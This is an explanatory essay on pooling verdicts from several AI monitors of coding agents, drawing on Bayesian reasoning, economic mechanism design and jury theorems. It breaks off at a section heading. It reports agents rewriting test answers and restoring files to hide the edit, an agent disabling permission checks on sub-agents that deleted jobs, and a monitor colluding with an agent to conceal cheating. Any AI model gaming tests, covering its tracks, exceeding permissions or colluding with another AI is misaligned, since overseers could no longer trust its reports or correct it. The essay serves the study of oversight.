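# Pooling Many AI Monitors When One Party Alone Holds the Decisive Fact

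## The setting: several monitors, one verdict and a missing fact

An AI agent is a system that works on a computer largely by itself. It reads and writes files, runs programs, looks at the results and chooses its next step. AI companies now use agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. The agents take more steps than anyone has time to read, so the companies have other AI models read the record of an agent's work. A monitor is any person or model that examines an agent's work or messages and reports whether something is wrong.

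*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. After the agents have acted, monitor models go through the transcripts and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged transcripts, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. As far as GovAI is aware, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about this kind of monitoring.

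The overseer is whoever must act on the result, whether a reviewer, a team or a company. When several monitors report, the overseer also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure such as a majority or weighted vote that turns their reports into one verdict. Researchers who want to miss as little as possible often treat a single alarm as enough. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for catching coding agents that cheat. Their most thorough scheme used five AI judges and two mechanical checks, and any one flag sent the run to a human. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) similarly counts a run as cheating if either an AI judge that reads the final code or an audit of changes to the test files flags it.

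One reason to use several monitors is that if one overlooks something, another may catch it. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) calls a single monitor an obvious single point of failure, but also finds that adding more helps less as the monitors improve. A better reason is that different monitors can look at different things. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. A pilot of 40 runs produced one cheat, a piece of code written to fit the faulty test. An AI judge recognised it, but a set of fixed rules applied to the computer's own records had missed it. The pilot also produced one attempt to reach the network, which the judge missed and only the operating system's traffic counter caught.

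Combining monitors helps in these examples because the evidence lay somewhere among them. It does not help in the harder situation, where a single party, which may be one of the monitors or the agent, holds the decisive fact. A fact is decisive if it would settle whether the agent misbehaved once the overseer knew it.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor can only judge what it receives, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows what that typically is. Each of its 3,010 items pairs a task request with a model's solution or a step-by-step record of how the model worked. Half the items contain misbehaviour, such as insecure code, reasoning bent towards a hint in the question, or a trick that satisfies the grader without doing the task. The other half contain harmless responses to the same requests. Only some items include the model's written reasoning. The monitor answers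 yes or no to whether an item contains misbehaviour, and in a second version of the test it must also quote the evidence for a yes.

Yang and colleagues score monitors on two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving items that the monitor passes as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Across 22 models, miss rates ran from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced misses on open breaches of safety rules but caused many more false alarms. It did little for reasoning influenced by a hint, perhaps because no single passage reveals the influence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better, but they would still receive the same input, a request and a record of the response.

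Designs differ in how much of the agent's record the monitors see. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), they see the user's requests, the agent's tool calls (its commands to programs and services) and the outputs, and return a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They see none of the agent's reasoning, because written reasoning can be illegible or unfaithful and future models may not write any. The monitor prompt in *Telling FIBS* (2026) also includes the agent's messages and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Other work supports showing monitors more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to monitor thinking, actions and network activity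 together.

The AI judges in *EvilGenie* receive little information, only the problem statement and the agent's final solution file. If an agent tampers with the tests but leaves its solution alone, the judges see no evidence of the tampering, however capable they are. Gabor and colleagues have a separate check for edited test files, which covers this gap.

### An agent that may have changed the answers

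Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests. Each test runs the program and compares the output with a reference answer stored in a file the agent can edit. The agent can therefore pass the tests either by repairing the program or by changing the reference answers to match the faulty output. A log records the agent's actions, but it starts after any change to the answers would have happened, so only the agent knows whether it changed them.

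The late log is still worth reading, because an alteration sometimes leaves a trace in it. The agent might later run a command that makes sense only if the file had changed, for instance. Innocent runs occasionally produce something that looks the same. The example needs three numbers, invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

- The chance that the agent altered the answers, before anyone reads the log, is 10%.
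- If it did, the log contains a trace 20% of the time.
- If it did not, the log contains a false trace 2% of the time.

The story resembles real cases. The agents in *EvilGenie* could edit both the test script and the file of test cases, and Gabor and colleagues count changing the accepted answers as cheating. Ghosh found three runs in which the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote an impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original file with its next command, so the final files looked untouched. The edits survived only in a log that the agent could not reach, which had been running from the start and would have missed them if it had started a few commands later.

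### Reading the log with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much a trace, or the lack of one, should change the overseer's mind. It combines the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives with the probabilities of that evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and gives the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. The easiest way to see how it works is to imagine 1,000 runs of the example.

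| | Trace in the log | Clean log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers altered | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Answers not altered | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

An overseer who finds a trace is in one of the 38 runs in the first column, and the agent altered the answers in 20 of them. As a formula:

P(altered | trace) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.020 / 0.038 ≈ 53%

The vertical bar means "given". For a clean log, the same calculation gives 80 / 962, or 8.3%. So a trace raises the probability from 10% to just over 50%, while a clean log lowers it only slightly.

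The rule can also be written in odds, which are easier to use when there is more than one report. The starting odds of alteration are 1 to 9. A trace is ten times as likely after an alteration as without one (20% against 2%), so it multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 9, which is the same 53% probability as before. A clean log multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82.

The best possible reader of this log answers "altered" if there is a trace and "not altered" otherwise. That reader is right in 20 + 882 runs out of 1,000, or 90.2% of the time. Always answering "not altered" without opening the log would be right 90% of the time, so reading the log adds only two correct verdicts per 1,000 runs.

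Accuracy is a crude measure here. The reader of the log catches 20 alterations that the other person would miss, but also makes 18 false accusations. In the terms that Yang and colleagues use, the best reader has a miss rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. An overseer who considers a missed alteration far worse than a wasted afternoon could reasonably decide that a probability of 8.3% is too high and have the answers checked after every clean log. That choice depends on how the overseer weighs the two errors and doesn't change the probability.

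The remaining 98 runs are the 80 with an alteration but a clean log and the 18 honest ones with a false trace. In these runs the log is misleading evidence, meaning that even its best possible reading gives the wrong verdict.

### When a second report adds something

Now suppose two monitors report a trace. If both read the same log, the probability stays at 53%, because any careful reader would find a trace that another careful reader had found, so the second report adds no evidence. Multiplying by ten for each report would take the odds from 1 to 9 up to 100 to 9, or 92%, but that counts the same evidence twice.

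The 92% would be correct if the second monitor had its own log, say from another machine, with the same 20% and 2% chances and no connection to the first log except through the alteration itself. The two reports would then be conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the agent had altered the answers would learn nothing about one report from hearing the other. Reports from two monitors reading the same log are not conditionally independent. Someone who knew that the agent had altered the answers would put the chance of a trace report from the second monitor at 20%, but would raise it to near 100% after hearing that the first monitor had reported a trace.

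Two good monitors with separate evidence can meet the condition and still often agree, because both are responding to the same event. The condition fails when monitors' scores rise and fall together even among cases where the true answer is the same, which is common in practice. When Jha compared 24 monitors on programs that all contained a hidden backdoor, the competent ones tended to give high and low scores to the same programs, because some backdoors are easier for everyone to spot.

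Real monitors also misread things, so adding another reader of the same log helps, because it may catch a trace that the others overlooked. But this only brings the group closer to the best possible reading of the log, so a majority vote among the monitors can't exceed 90.2% either.

### Who holds the fact

What a group of monitors can achieve therefore depends heavily on its pool, which is everything the monitors would know if they shared all their knowledge with one another. There are four possible arrangements for the answer file, and they call for different remedies.

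The monitors may all see the same evidence. For example, five monitors might read one log, which is then their common evidence. If the log had started early enough to record the edit itself, using five monitors would be a sensible precaution against one of them missing it. Because the log started too late, they can approach 90.2% but not exceed it.

The evidence may instead be split among the monitors. Suppose one monitor knows that the answer file last changed at 14:02, and another knows that the agent had sole use of the machine from 13:50 until logging began at 14:10. Together, these facts show that the agent changed the file, though neither monitor could establish that alone. The monitors can therefore settle the question if they share what they know. If they share only verdicts, each will probably say "not altered", and so will the majority.

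Alternatively, one honest monitor may hold the decisive fact because it kept a copy of the answer file from before the agent started, and that copy differs from the current file. Four other monitors have read a clean log, put the chance of alteration at 8.3% and voted that the file was unaltered. A simple majority vote would overrule the monitor with the copy. Whether the overseer learns the truth depends on how the aggregation rule treats a lone dissenter and on whether that monitor can produce its copy for others to inspect.

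Finally, the fact may be known only to the agent, or only to the agent and its allies, with no copy or earlier log to reveal it. It is then exclusive information, which roughly means that the others could not work it out even by combining everything they have. The original example is of this kind. It also shows that two of the arrangements can hold at once, since the monitors share a log while the agent keeps the fact. An ally on the panel makes matters worse. It has learned the truth from the agent, but it will protect the agent by voting "not altered" whatever the log contains.

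A case from Anthropic comes close to this last arrangement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarizing the company's own document, describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake and meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Adding more monitors would not have helped without logs for them to read.

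## What it means for one party alone to hold a fact

The four arrangements of the answer-file example differ in what the group knows between its members and in what one member knows that the others could not work out. Logicians have an exact definition of the first idea, and economists have one of the second.

### What a group knows between its members

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, describes what a party knows by listing the possible situations, or worlds, that the party cannot rule out. The party knows a fact if it holds in every world on the list. The answer-file example has four worlds, because the agent either altered the answers or did not, and the log either contains a trace or does not. A monitor that finds a clean log still has two worlds on its list, one with an alteration and one without, so it does not know whether the agent altered the answers.

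A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if pooling what its members know would yield the fact. To pool their knowledge, take every member's list and keep only the worlds that appear on all of them. If Kᵢ(w) is the list of party i when the true world is w, then:

group G has distributed knowledge of a fact at w if the fact holds in every world in the intersection of the lists Kᵢ(w), for all i in G

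Twenty monitors that read the same clean log all have the same list of two possible worlds, so pooling their lists rules out neither world. An agent that altered the answers but has not seen the log has a different list of two worlds, both of which include the alteration. Only one world is on both lists, so the monitors and the agent together have distributed knowledge of the alteration, which the monitors alone lack.

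The definition doesn't measure how heavily a group relies on one member. A panel of five monitors has distributed knowledge that the answer file was altered whether one monitor or all five kept a copy of the original. But if only one kept a copy, the panel loses the fact as soon as that monitor lies or breaks down, whereas if all five did, the panel would keep it even after losing four of the copies.

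### When the others could fill the gap

The economic idea comes from *Implementation in differential information economies* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 1986), which studies how to reach good outcomes when people hold different private information and might lie about it. Its condition is nonexclusive information. *Implementation Theory in Economies with Incomplete Information* (Wettstein, 1986) defines this to mean that any N − 1 of the N people can tell the true state of the world by pooling what they know.

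Wettstein's model includes a simple case of this. Each person privately sees one number, and everyone knows that the numbers add up to zero. If two of three people see 4 and −1, the third must have seen −3. Only the third person saw that number, but the other two can detect a lie about it by combining theirs.

McLean and Postlewaite (2003), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility with Aggregate Uncertainty*, put the condition in terms of probability. Let θ be the state of the world, tᵢ what party i has observed, t everyone's observations together, and t₋ᵢ everyone's except party i's. Information is nonexclusive if

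P(θ | t) = P(θ | t₋ᵢ) for every party i and every t that can occur.

The equation means that someone who already has everyone else's observations learns nothing more about the state from party i's. If it fails for a party, that party has exclusive information.

The two versions give different results when nobody knows the answer. Without the agent, the twenty monitors with the late log satisfy the probability version, because removing one monitor leaves the chance of alteration at 8.3% after a clean log. They still fail Wettstein's version, because no nineteen of them can tell whether the agent altered the file. So a panel whose members have no exclusive information may still lack the decisive fact. If the agent counts as a party, neither version is satisfied, since the probability is 8.3% without the agent's knowledge and either 0 or 100% with it.

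### From yes or no to a degree

Few real panels meet the condition exactly. Two monitors may read almost the same records, or one may have a slightly better copy. McLean and Postlewaite (1999), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 2002, therefore measured how far a party is from being redundant. Their measure, informational size, is

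νᵢ = max over tᵢ and tᵢ′ of min { ε ≥ 0 : Prob( ‖P(·|t₋ᵢ, tᵢ) − P(·|t₋ᵢ, tᵢ′)‖ > ε | tᵢ ) ≤ ε }.

Suppose party i has observed tᵢ and all the others report honestly. An observer who hears every report forms one belief if party i reports tᵢ and another if it reports tᵢ′. The double bars denote the distance between these beliefs, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes in each state's probability. With two states, that is twice the change in either probability, so a move from 10% to 30% counts as 0.4.

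Party i does not know what the others have seen, so it cannot be sure how much a false report would matter. For each observation the party might make and each report it might give, the formula uses the smallest ε for which the chance of a shift larger than ε is no more than ε. The party's size is the largest of these values. The formula excludes combinations of reports that could never occur honestly, because they would immediately show that somebody was wrong. Size lies between 0 and 1, and McLean and Postlewaite prove that information is nonexclusive, in the probability version, exactly when every party's size is zero.

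The running example gives both extremes and a case in between:

- If only one monitor reads the log, its report puts the chance of alteration at either 53% or 8.3%. The shift is certain, and its length is 2 × (0.526 − 0.083), so the monitor's size is 0.89.
- If twenty monitors read the log without mistakes, each has size zero. A single false report would contradict the other nineteen, and such a combination cannot occur honestly.
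- The agent has size 1. Whatever the log contains, its report, if the observer could trust it, would move the probability all the way from 0 to 100% or back.

The formula compares one report with another. After a clean log, the probability would be 8.3% if the agent stayed silent and 100% if it truthfully confessed.

Monitors' mistakes hardly matter in a panel of twenty. If each monitor independently misreads the log one time in twenty, the effect of any one report is still below one in ten thousand, because it changes the overall conclusion only when the other nineteen reports are almost evenly split.

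A party's informational size depends little on how much it knows. If the log had started on time, each of the twenty monitors would know for certain what the agent did, yet each would have size zero. The only reader of the late log knows much less but has size 0.89.

A large size also does not prove that the overseer needs the party. McLean and Postlewaite describe one person who knows the state perfectly among many who each have a weak independent signal. That person's size is large, yet a mediator could ignore that person and rely on the others. The overseer could likewise ignore the agent if the company had a hundred late logs like the first, conditionally independent of one another. An overseer who read all hundred as well as possible would be wrong less than once in a thousand runs. The agent's size would still be 1, because its report would settle even the rare case that the logs left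 in doubt.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a second log started on time but sits unopened on a backup server. No monitor can use it to rule out any world, so the fact is outside the monitors' pool and exclusive to the agent until someone opens the file. The same was true of the briefly rewritten tests that Ghosh found, until someone examined the log that had recorded them. It is therefore worth listing what a panel could look up separately from what it knows, because reading a file is usually the easiest remedy.

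The definitions do worse with a fact that anyone could compute in principle but nobody can compute in practice. For example, the correct reference answers might have come from a simulation that nobody has the resources to run again. Everyone has the simulation's code, which allows only one set of answers, so the code and the current file together determine whether the file is still correct. Standard epistemic logic treats every party as knowing all the consequences of what it knows, an assumption called logical omniscience. By that standard, all the monitors already know about the alteration. The probabilities in McLean and Postlewaite's formula rest on the same assumption, so the agent's size comes out as zero even though, in practice, only the agent knows about the alteration.

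The remedy is to distinguish the information a party holds from the information it can use. We can do this by setting a budget of computing time and replacing P(θ | t₋ᵢ) with the best estimate the others could reach within that budget. A party then has exclusive information, for practical purposes, if its report would improve on that estimate. In the simulation example, this restores the agent's size to 1. Whether a fact is exclusive now depends on the budget, so a fact can stop being exclusive when more computing time becomes available.

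Ordinary monitors differ in the same way. Yang and colleagues gave every model they tested the same items, yet some missed far more of the misbehaviour than others. The strongest monitor on a panel may therefore be the only one able to use a fact that every member has been given. It can share what it found if the others can check the finding once it is pointed out. They may be unable to do so when the finding is a flaw deep in a long argument, which is one of the difficulties for debate.

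The definitions also fail when two allies share a fact. Suppose the agent has told one member of the panel what it did. Neither ally has exclusive information on its own, because the other knows the same fact, so each has size zero. Yet the overseer learns nothing if both lie. The definitions assume that everyone except the party in question reports honestly, and collusion breaks that assumption. Treating the two allies as a single party corrects this by giving the pair size 1, since the fact is exclusive to them.

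Finally, nobody may know the fact, in which case it is exclusive to no one. For instance, the agent's session might have ended with neither the company nor the agent keeping a record of it. In the probability version, information is then nonexclusive and every party has size zero, but Wettstein's version fails because no group can tell what happened. Perfect honesty from every party would make little difference, since only new evidence could settle the question.

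### Why redundant parties are cheap to keep honest

Economists wanted these definitions to find out when people will tell the truth about what they know. McLean and Postlewaite describe a trading procedure for people with nonexclusive information. Everyone reports what they observed. If the reports are consistent, the group carries out an efficient trade that leaves nobody worse off than not trading. Otherwise, everyone keeps what they started with. A single liar either changes nothing or cancels a trade that would have done them no harm, so nobody gains by lying alone. Wettstein proves more broadly that when three or more people have nonexclusive information and some technical conditions hold, a designer can write rules under which self-interested play leads only to outcomes the designer wants.

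When parties are nearly redundant, a party can gain by lying, but not often. In an example from McLean and Postlewaite, three sellers have one item each. In good times an item is worth 20 to its seller and 23 to a buyer, and in bad times 4 and 7. Good and bad times are equally likely. Each seller receives a private signal about whether times are good or bad, and the buyers receive none. The price has to depend on what the sellers report, and every seller wants the buyers to believe times are good.

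The proposed rule follows the majority. If most sellers report good times, a seller who agreed with the majority receives 22 and one who did not receives 21. If most report bad times, the prices are 6 and 5. Consider a seller who has seen a bad signal and thinks of reporting a good one. If the other two disagree with each other, the lie decides the outcome and raises the price from 6 to 22. If both others report bad times, the lie costs 1. If both report good times, it gains 1. Working through the probabilities gives these results for different levels of accuracy:

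| Accuracy of each signal | Chance that the other two disagree | Informational size | Expected gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 0.40 | +7.64 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.20 | +2.24 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.02 | −0.64 |

When accuracy is above about 97%, a one-unit difference in price is enough to make honesty the better choice for the seller. The seller could still gain 16 units by being dishonest, but would have the chance so rarely that a small, nearly certain penalty outweighs the possible gain.

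The penalty works only because a seller's own signal is a good guide to what the others will report. McLean and Postlewaite call the strength of this link the variability of beliefs. If the signals were no better than coin tosses, each seller would have zero informational size, but a liar would be as likely as an honest seller to end up in the majority, so the penalty would not discourage lying. Their general theorem therefore requires informational size to be small relative to variability. When it is small enough, there is a procedure in which each party does best by being honest if the others are honest, and the outcome is almost as good as if nobody had any secrets. The main result of the 1999 paper also assumes that the parties' pooled information nearly determines the state, though the paper extends the result to some cases where real uncertainty remains. The 2003 paper on aggregate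 uncertainty drops this assumption, which matters for a panel whose pooled information is a late log.

In *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*, McLean and Postlewaite (2003) separate whether rewards can make bidders honest from how large those rewards must be. Each bidder has private information that affects what the object is worth to the others, as when oil companies have each tested the same tract of land. If the bidders' beliefs vary at all with what they have seen, some scheme of rewards makes honesty worthwhile, however large each bidder's informational size, but the rewards may have to be very large. If each bidder's informational size is small relative to how much its beliefs vary, the rewards can be kept below any limit the seller chooses. In principle, then, payments could make even an agent with size 1 honest, since its actions affect what the log is likely to contain, and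 peer prediction builds on links of this kind. But the result that rewards can be kept small does not apply to such an agent.

An overseer who consults monitors is more like the army commander in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2008). The commander wants to attack only if the enemy is weak. The field officers know more about the enemy, but may want to avoid battle even if the enemy is weak. The commander asks each officer for an assessment and a preferred action, and usually follows the majority's assessment, but occasionally picks one officer at random. If that officer's assessment agrees with the majority's, the commander takes the action the officer prefers, and otherwise acts at random. The commander thus encourages honesty by accepting an occasional bad decision instead of paying the officers. Gerardi and colleagues prove that these bad decisions can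 be made very rare if the experts are highly accurate, or if there are enough of them.

All of these results require that the parties care about the rewards, understand the odds and expect the others to be honest, and that the commander keep the promise to take an action that may be plainly wrong. Even then, honesty is only one possible outcome. Gerardi and colleagues point out that if every officer reports a strong enemy, no single officer may have a reason to report anything else, and the officers may all prefer this outcome. For AI monitors, even the assumption that they care about the rewards is doubtful, because it is unclear what would count as a reward to a trained model outside its training.

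Gerardi and colleagues also note a drawback of redundancy that arises before anyone can lie. Their experts get information without effort. An expert who had to work for it would have little reason to do so, because one more report hardly affects the decision. A panel of twenty monitors on one log has the same weakness if careful reading takes effort, since the other nineteen are likely to find whatever is there.

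## Voting: jury theorems and panels of AI judges

The most common way to combine several verdicts is to count them. The mathematical case for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a large jury of fairly reliable people will almost always reach the right verdict by majority vote. Designers of AI panels often rely on the same reasoning, but it requires voters to make their errors independently, and monitors reading the same log do not.

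### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter chooses the correct verdict with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- Independence: the votes are conditionally independent given the truth.

The majority is then correct with probability

M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

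where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters form a majority. According to the theorem, M(n, p) rises towards 1 as n grows. The reason is the law of large numbers. In a big group, the share of voters who are right settles close to p, which is more than half. If p were below one half, the same reasoning would make a large majority almost certainly wrong.

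### When every voter reads the same evidence

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) describe a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair and finds it convincing evidence of guilt, and additional jurors would too.

In their model, the truth X produces a single body of evidence E, and the jurors vote on the strength of E alone. For any particular evidence e, let f(e) be the verdict of an ideal observer who sees e but not the truth. This is the best possible reading of e, and e is misleading when f(e) is wrong. The model makes three assumptions:

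- Common signal: once the evidence is fixed, the truth makes no further difference to how anyone votes.
- Competence: each vote matches f(e) with some probability pₑ greater than one half, which may be higher for clear evidence than for murky evidence.
- Independence: once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another.

Competence now means skill at reading the evidence, whereas in Condorcet's theorem it meant a tendency to hit on the truth. The result is that, as the number of voters grows,

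P(majority correct | X = x) converges to P(f(E) = x | X = x),

which is the probability that the evidence is not misleading when the truth is x. The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix one body of evidence e. Each vote matches f(e) with probability pₑ, independently of the others. This is Condorcet's situation, with "matches the best reading" in place of "is correct".
2. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes that match f(e) settles at pₑ, which is above one half. The probability that the majority chooses f(e) therefore tends to 1.
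3. By the common signal assumption, step 2 still holds if we also fix the truth x. So for this e, the majority's chance of being correct tends to 1 if f(e) = x, and to 0 if e is misleading.
4. Now average over all the evidence that could arise when the truth is x: P(majority correct | X = x) = Σ P(E = e | X = x) × P(majority chooses x | E = e). In the limit, evidence whose best reading is x keeps its full weight in this sum, and misleading evidence drops out. The total weight that remains is P(f(E) = x | X = x). If there are infinitely many possible bodies of evidence, the limit still carries through the average, because no probability exceeds 1.

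The model covers jurors who missed part of the evidence, since what they noticed is still part of E. It also covers jurors who talk before they vote, if we count the discussion as part of E. Its third assumption is probably too optimistic for AI monitors, because models may misread the same log in the same way. If they do, the panel can stay well short of the limit however large it grows.

### Two worked examples

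Take evidence whose best reading is right 90% of the time, and voters who each read it correctly 80% of the time. A voter reaches the truth either by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence, so each is right with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The table compares these voters with independent voters who are also right 74% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority correct, independent voters | Majority correct, shared evidence |
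|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 81.7% |
| 11 | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| 101 | over 99.9999% | 90.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% |

With three voters, the panels' error rates differ by 1.5 percentage points, so the difference would be hard to detect in a small trial. With 101 voters, the independent panel is wrong about once in eight million cases and the other panel once in ten.

In the answer-file example, an alteration leaves a trace 20% of the time, so the share of alterations that the majority detects converges to 20% as the panel grows. If each monitor misreads the log one time in twenty, as before, a single monitor flags 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23% of alterations, while a panel of five flags 20.1%. The panel detects fewer because some of the single monitor's detections come from misreading a clean log when the agent happens to be guilty. Voting removes most misreadings, so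 false alarms also fall, from 6.8% of honest runs to 2.1%.

In their 2004 version, Dietrich and List add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much doubt the court tolerates. The late log is an example, since a trace leaves the probability of alteration at 53% no matter how many monitors report it.

### Why a cleverer rule does not help

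Majority voting is a crude rule, and one might hope that a better one would get past the limit. A theorem called the data-processing inequality rules this out. It concerns mutual information, I(X; E), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from observing E, measured in bits. Here the truth affects the evidence, the evidence affects the monitors' reports, and the reports determine the verdict. Nothing about the truth reaches the verdict by another route, so

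I(X; verdict) ≤ I(X; all reports) ≤ I(X; E).

Before anyone reads the log, the uncertainty about whether the agent altered the answers is 0.469 bits. Reading the log removes 0.034 bits on average, or about 7% of that uncertainty. No vote, weighting or trained aggregator can remove more on average if its only inputs come from monitors of that log. Giving more weight to better-informed voters can't help here because no voter is better informed than the others.

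Error rates face a similar limit. Any rule based on the log flags logs with a trace at some rate a and clean logs at some rate b. It therefore detects 0.20a + 0.80b of alterations and wrongly flags 0.02a + 0.98b of honest runs. The difference is 0.18(a − b), so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 18 percentage points. A rule that acts on a single alarm can push detection far above 20%, but only by also flagging many honest runs. With twenty monitors that each misread one log in twenty, at least one will raise an alarm on 64% of clean logs. The rule then flags 71% of alterations and 65% of honest runs.

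Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a version of the inequality for models that talk to one another. If the models' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond the evidence they all share, then no transcript of their conversation does either, so reading it cannot improve on the best judgment possible from the shared evidence alone. The same holds for a panel of judges that hears a debate, if the debaters have only the shared evidence. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) finds that when voters have separate evidence, votes and debates can lose some of what the voters collectively know.

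These results concern an ideal reader with unlimited computing time. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, real models can gain from further attempts, longer reasoning or discussion, because these help them use evidence they already have. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how close a panel comes to the ideal reader.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

When judges tend to err on the same items, the number of judges overstates how much their agreement is worth. The usual correction is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Let each of n judges err with probability q, and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the panel's average error is

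(1/n²) × [n q(1 − q) + n(n − 1) c q(1 − q)] = q(1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n.

For m independent judges the variance would be q(1 − q)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c),

which statisticians call the Kish formula, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. As n grows, m approaches 1/c. In the first worked example, the correlation between any two voters who share the evidence is 0.17, so an unlimited number of them is worth 5.9 independent votes. That agrees well with the 90% limit, since a majority of five independent voters at 74% would be right 88.6% of the time and a majority of seven 92.0%.

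Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The main task was natural language inference. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and on a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these datasets, drawn equally from the thirds with low, moderate and high human disagreement. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI responses.

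To find out what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each answer, separately for each correct label and level of difficulty. Kohli then simulated the nine votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
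| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel scored 22 points below the prediction for independent judges and barely above its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The first five judges supplied 90% of the effective votes, and by the formula, no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

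Changes to the procedure made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family (0.44) than across families (0.39), and each of the three most correlated pairs joined judges from different companies.

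Better aggregation closed little of the gap. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a plain majority. Weighting judges by their accuracy, measured against the correct answers, raised the score to only 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets. A third method, which sets weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

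Kohli infers that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote when the effective number is about 2.2. The effective number doesn't support this, because its formula describes a simple average of the judges and sets no limit on what other rules can do with the same votes. Some answers marked wrong against the reference labels may also be reasonable answers to unclear questions. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the human annotators. Unclear questions can hardly explain the whole shortfall, though, since the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

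Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges made from five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes. The paper also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 items from a later version of RewardBench. These three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

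Hossain and colleagues also show that the effective number can be misleading. They changed some reference answers so that judges with a common bias towards one answer position were wrong together. When a fifth of the items were of this kind, decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time. Yet the effective number had risen from 3.4 to 6.0, because the biased judges now disagreed sharply with the others. This lowered the correlation between votes, which the formula counts as greater independence.

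### When varied models do help

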